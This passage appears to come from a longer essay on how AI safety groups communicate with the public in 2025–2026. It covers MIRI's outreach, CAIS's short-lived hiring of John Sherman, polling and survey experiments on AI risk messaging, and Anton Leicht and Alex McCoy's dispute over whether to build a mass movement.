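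Reviewers disagreed sharply. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treated the truth of the central claim as the only question that mattered. Kraus (2025), reviewing for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, was not convinced that the claim had been settled. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* compared MIRI with moderates, who prefer gradual measures and a moderate tone. Moderates think their approach keeps academia, industry and government willing to talk, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious wording. Each side says what it sincerely believes and also, conveniently, thinks its own style is better public relations, though neither had much data to support this.

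According to *MIRI Newsletter 125*, MIRI's communications team had grown from five to thirteen people by March 2026, helped by donations that included $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. That summer the institute introduced AI StopWatch, a daily commentary that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI wrote in *Announcing* (2026) that it hoped readers who came for those subjects would then consider the long-term danger.

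Bourgon, Soares and MIRI's researchers still handled most of the institute's talks with policymakers. At the end of 2025, MIRI was looking for people with policy experience, more spokespeople, and someone to measure which arguments work. It had prioritized public communication for two years by then, so it was rather late in seeking someone to measure results.

### Sherman, Nadhiri and the content creators

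The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit separate from CAIP, had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2025 it hired John Sherman as director of public engagement. Sherman had spent decades in television and video production and won a Peabody Award for journalism. He became alarmed after reading Yudkowsky's TIME article and started a podcast about AI risk, which gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months. CAIS wanted him to create more podcasts, film emotional advertisements, work with influencers and act as its national spokesperson.

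Sherman left a little over two weeks later. According to Transformer, podcast clips had surfaced in which he said people should respond to the race by burning down AI companies' labs. CAIS said the connotations of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman told Transformer he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the race down once they knew about the risk.

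In *dirk's quick takes*, a forum user criticised CAIS for giving in to a pressure campaign. Someone replied that if CAIS was going to dismiss Sherman for this, it should not have hired him. That seems right, because CAIS knew his style and had chosen to advertise it. Its own announcement had quoted him as saying that AI would leave readers' families "slaughtered". But CAIS had apparently not agreed limits with him, which a campaign's press office would normally do before a new spokesperson gave an interview.

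Those limits became more important on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. PauseAI condemned the attack. One case can't show that alarming language causes violence, and Transformer notes that decades of climate campaigning did not lead to the attacks on oil executives that one might have feared. Political organising may even give angry people an alternative to violence. Still, anyone who tells a mass audience that a few named executives may kill listeners' children has to say clearly what listeners should and should not do in response.

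CAIS next chose a very different person, Rochelle Nadhiri, who had run communications at the trading company Robinhood and managed a $50 million research fund at Meta, according to CAIS's *Center for AI Safety Names Former Robinhood and Meta Executive Rochelle Nadhiri* (2026). She handles media relations and explains the center's research to journalists, policymakers and the public. Her announcement doesn't mention the grassroots work that Sherman's had promised. A corporate communications chief is much less likely to embarrass her employer, but she may find it harder to reach people who distrust corporations.

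Sherman, who now runs his own non-profit, thinks the best messengers would be ordinary people who talk to their own communities. Akshyae Singh co-founded the Frame Fellowship, which takes a similar approach with people who already have an audience. It spends eight weeks helping content creators explain AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Singh complains that people in AI safety rarely try anything without absolute proof that it will work. The fellowship has not yet provided much proof that it works, because view counts don't measure whether viewers changed their minds.

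One Frame fellow, Michaël Trazzi, organised Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco in March 2026. Protesters asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to commit to pausing if every other major lab did the same. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came. The demand was well designed for coordination because no company would have to stop alone, but it was too hedged to excite a crowd. Anthropic made a similar conditional offer in June, though there is no sign that the protest prompted it.

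Campaign groups have also begun to employ professional organisers. CAIP employed a community organiser, and Humans First, a political advocacy group, hired Alex McCoy to build a coalition on the left. McCoy follows the community organising rule of putting the people most affected at the centre because they will fight hardest. A reader of Transformer objected that extinction would affect everyone equally. The objection is logical but misses McCoy's point about who will turn up to a meeting. A worker whose job is at risk this year has more reason to come than someone who faces the same distant danger as everyone else.

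In comments on the same article, some people who had joined AI safety groups from outside said that colleagues made them feel crazy or unwelcome if they did not share the most pessimistic views. If that is common, the groups will lose the people who best understand how outsiders think.

### Polls and experiments

Americans were worried about AI before most of these communicators started work. In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 50% in June 2025, three months before MIRI's book came out. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT, so AI products and the news about them probably raised concern more than any campaign did. In an NBC News poll from early 2026, AI had a lower net favourability rating among voters than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the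 agency carrying out Trump's deportations.

Few of these people think mainly about extinction. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, described by Transformer, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet the community has few women, particularly in technical jobs.

Experiments can test a message more directly. In three survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich randomly assigned about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants in every group remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophic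 risks.

This is fairly good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from other problems. It doesn't address the opposite fear, that talk of jobs and deepfakes will draw attention away from extinction. It also measures what people felt just after reading a headline, which may not last until they vote.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has used a simpler design. It asked people to list what might cause human extinction, showed them an article or video, and then asked again. In a comment on Bourgon's post, the group reported that Yudkowsky's TIME article did quite well. The results probably overstate the effect, because anyone who has just read an article about AI can guess which answer is expected.

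### When public pressure worked

In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a federal budget bill. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht credits popular opposition, which reached the Senate through Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. He adds that PauseAI's contribution was tiny compared with Bannon's. Bannon already had followers who trusted him, and he did not have to teach them about machine learning first. State officials from both parties had also objected to the moratorium, so public anger was not the only cause.

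The 2026 midterms are a less certain example. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) reported that the results favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. Trump announced joint guardrails with Xi Jinping later that month, but he already had other reasons to appear cautious.

It's harder to find a company that changed course because of public protest. A PauseAI campaign against Google DeepMind made national headlines in Britain, but that falls well short of a change in policy. The labs responded more visibly to their own employees, and OpenAI endorsed the employees' July letter.

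### Leicht and McCoy on a popular movement

Leicht wrote his essay in September 2025 to persuade donors not to build a mass movement for AI safety. His first argument is that a movement needs a fixed demand, while good AI policy keeps changing. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, or for a particular limit on training compute, would already be out of date. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union united very different people behind one goal, but nobody could redirect them to another cause afterward.

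Road safety campaigners can change their demands because everyone accepts road deaths as the measure of success. If seat belts don't save enough lives, they can ask for lower speed limits. There is no comparable measure of whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Leicht expects a movement without such a measure to drift towards more popular causes, such as opposition to big technology companies, especially before the 2028 presidential election.

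He also fears that organised support would make genuine support less believable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a senator thinks voters are equally likely to broadly oppose a bill or to hardly care about it, and her office then receives 5,000 angry calls. If no one is organising callers, the chance of so many calls might be 60% when voters oppose the bill and 10% when they hardly care. The calls should then raise her estimate of broad opposition from 50% to 86% (0.6 ÷ 0.7). If a well-funded group can produce calls whatever voters think, these chances might be 90% and 60%, and the same calls should raise her estimate only to 60% (0.9 ÷ 1.5).

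This is a sound warning about phone calls, but senators also have polls and election results, which donors can't manufacture as easily. After the midterms, politicians had better evidence of voters' mood than when Leicht was writing.

Leicht also wants to protect experts' credibility. Research on protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, provided the public can tell the two apart. Leicht doubts the public could do so in AI safety, where the same donors often fund both. For example, Moskovitz gave money to MIRI, and his fortune is also the main source of money for Coefficient Giving, which funds much more cautious groups. An opponent of an audit law could use a protester's worst remark against a research institute by pointing to their shared donor.

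McCoy told Transformer that this attitude is typical of a community that dislikes politics. He argues that Congress will eventually pass AI legislation, that organised groups will shape it, and that legislators will leave out AI safety advocates' concerns if the advocates don't take part. He thinks persuasion alone can never match the industry's money, so advocates need large groups as allies, such as workers, parents and people who live near data centres. In his view, these groups' complaints all stem from a few unaccountable executives and investors gathering enormous power.

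Events in 2026 gave each of them some support. Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February. Weeks later, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres, which Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* described as not quite what safety advocates had hoped for. Under such a law, American companies would expand more slowly but could still train a dangerous model in their existing data centres. Leicht had predicted this kind of mismatch, in which a politician satisfies voters who dislike AI without doing much about its worst risks.

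The midterms fit McCoy's account better than Leicht's. Anger about data centres, which McCoy counts as a symptom, contributed to Trump's change of tone. Leicht could answer that Trump's guardrails do not limit frontier development either. Congress had passed no new law by late November, so McCoy's central claim, about who shapes the text of a law, remains untested.

A movement rooted only in the left would also have little influence over a Republican administration. One reader of Transformer recalled that a plan to sell public land failed in 2025 partly because many Trump supporters objected. The reader thinks conservatives could come to oppose the AI race for their own reasons, such as not wanting to live on government payments with no way to improve their lives through work.

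Leicht recommends that the public speak through narrow organisations, each representing one group on one issue. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Unions and artists could have similar groups. McCoy wants many of the same people involved, but the two disagree about whether AI safety donors should bring them together in a single coalition, and whether the message should include extinction.

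In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, one interviewee suggested that the separate groups meet regularly to look for a shared aim. A union that wants limits on automation, for example, might support mandatory audits of frontier models if safety groups helped with its next contract dispute. Somebody would have to arrange that exchange. An experienced organiser would know what the union's members would accept and could tell the safety groups what the union would want in return. MIRI's writers would be poorly suited to this work because they have promised never to haggle.
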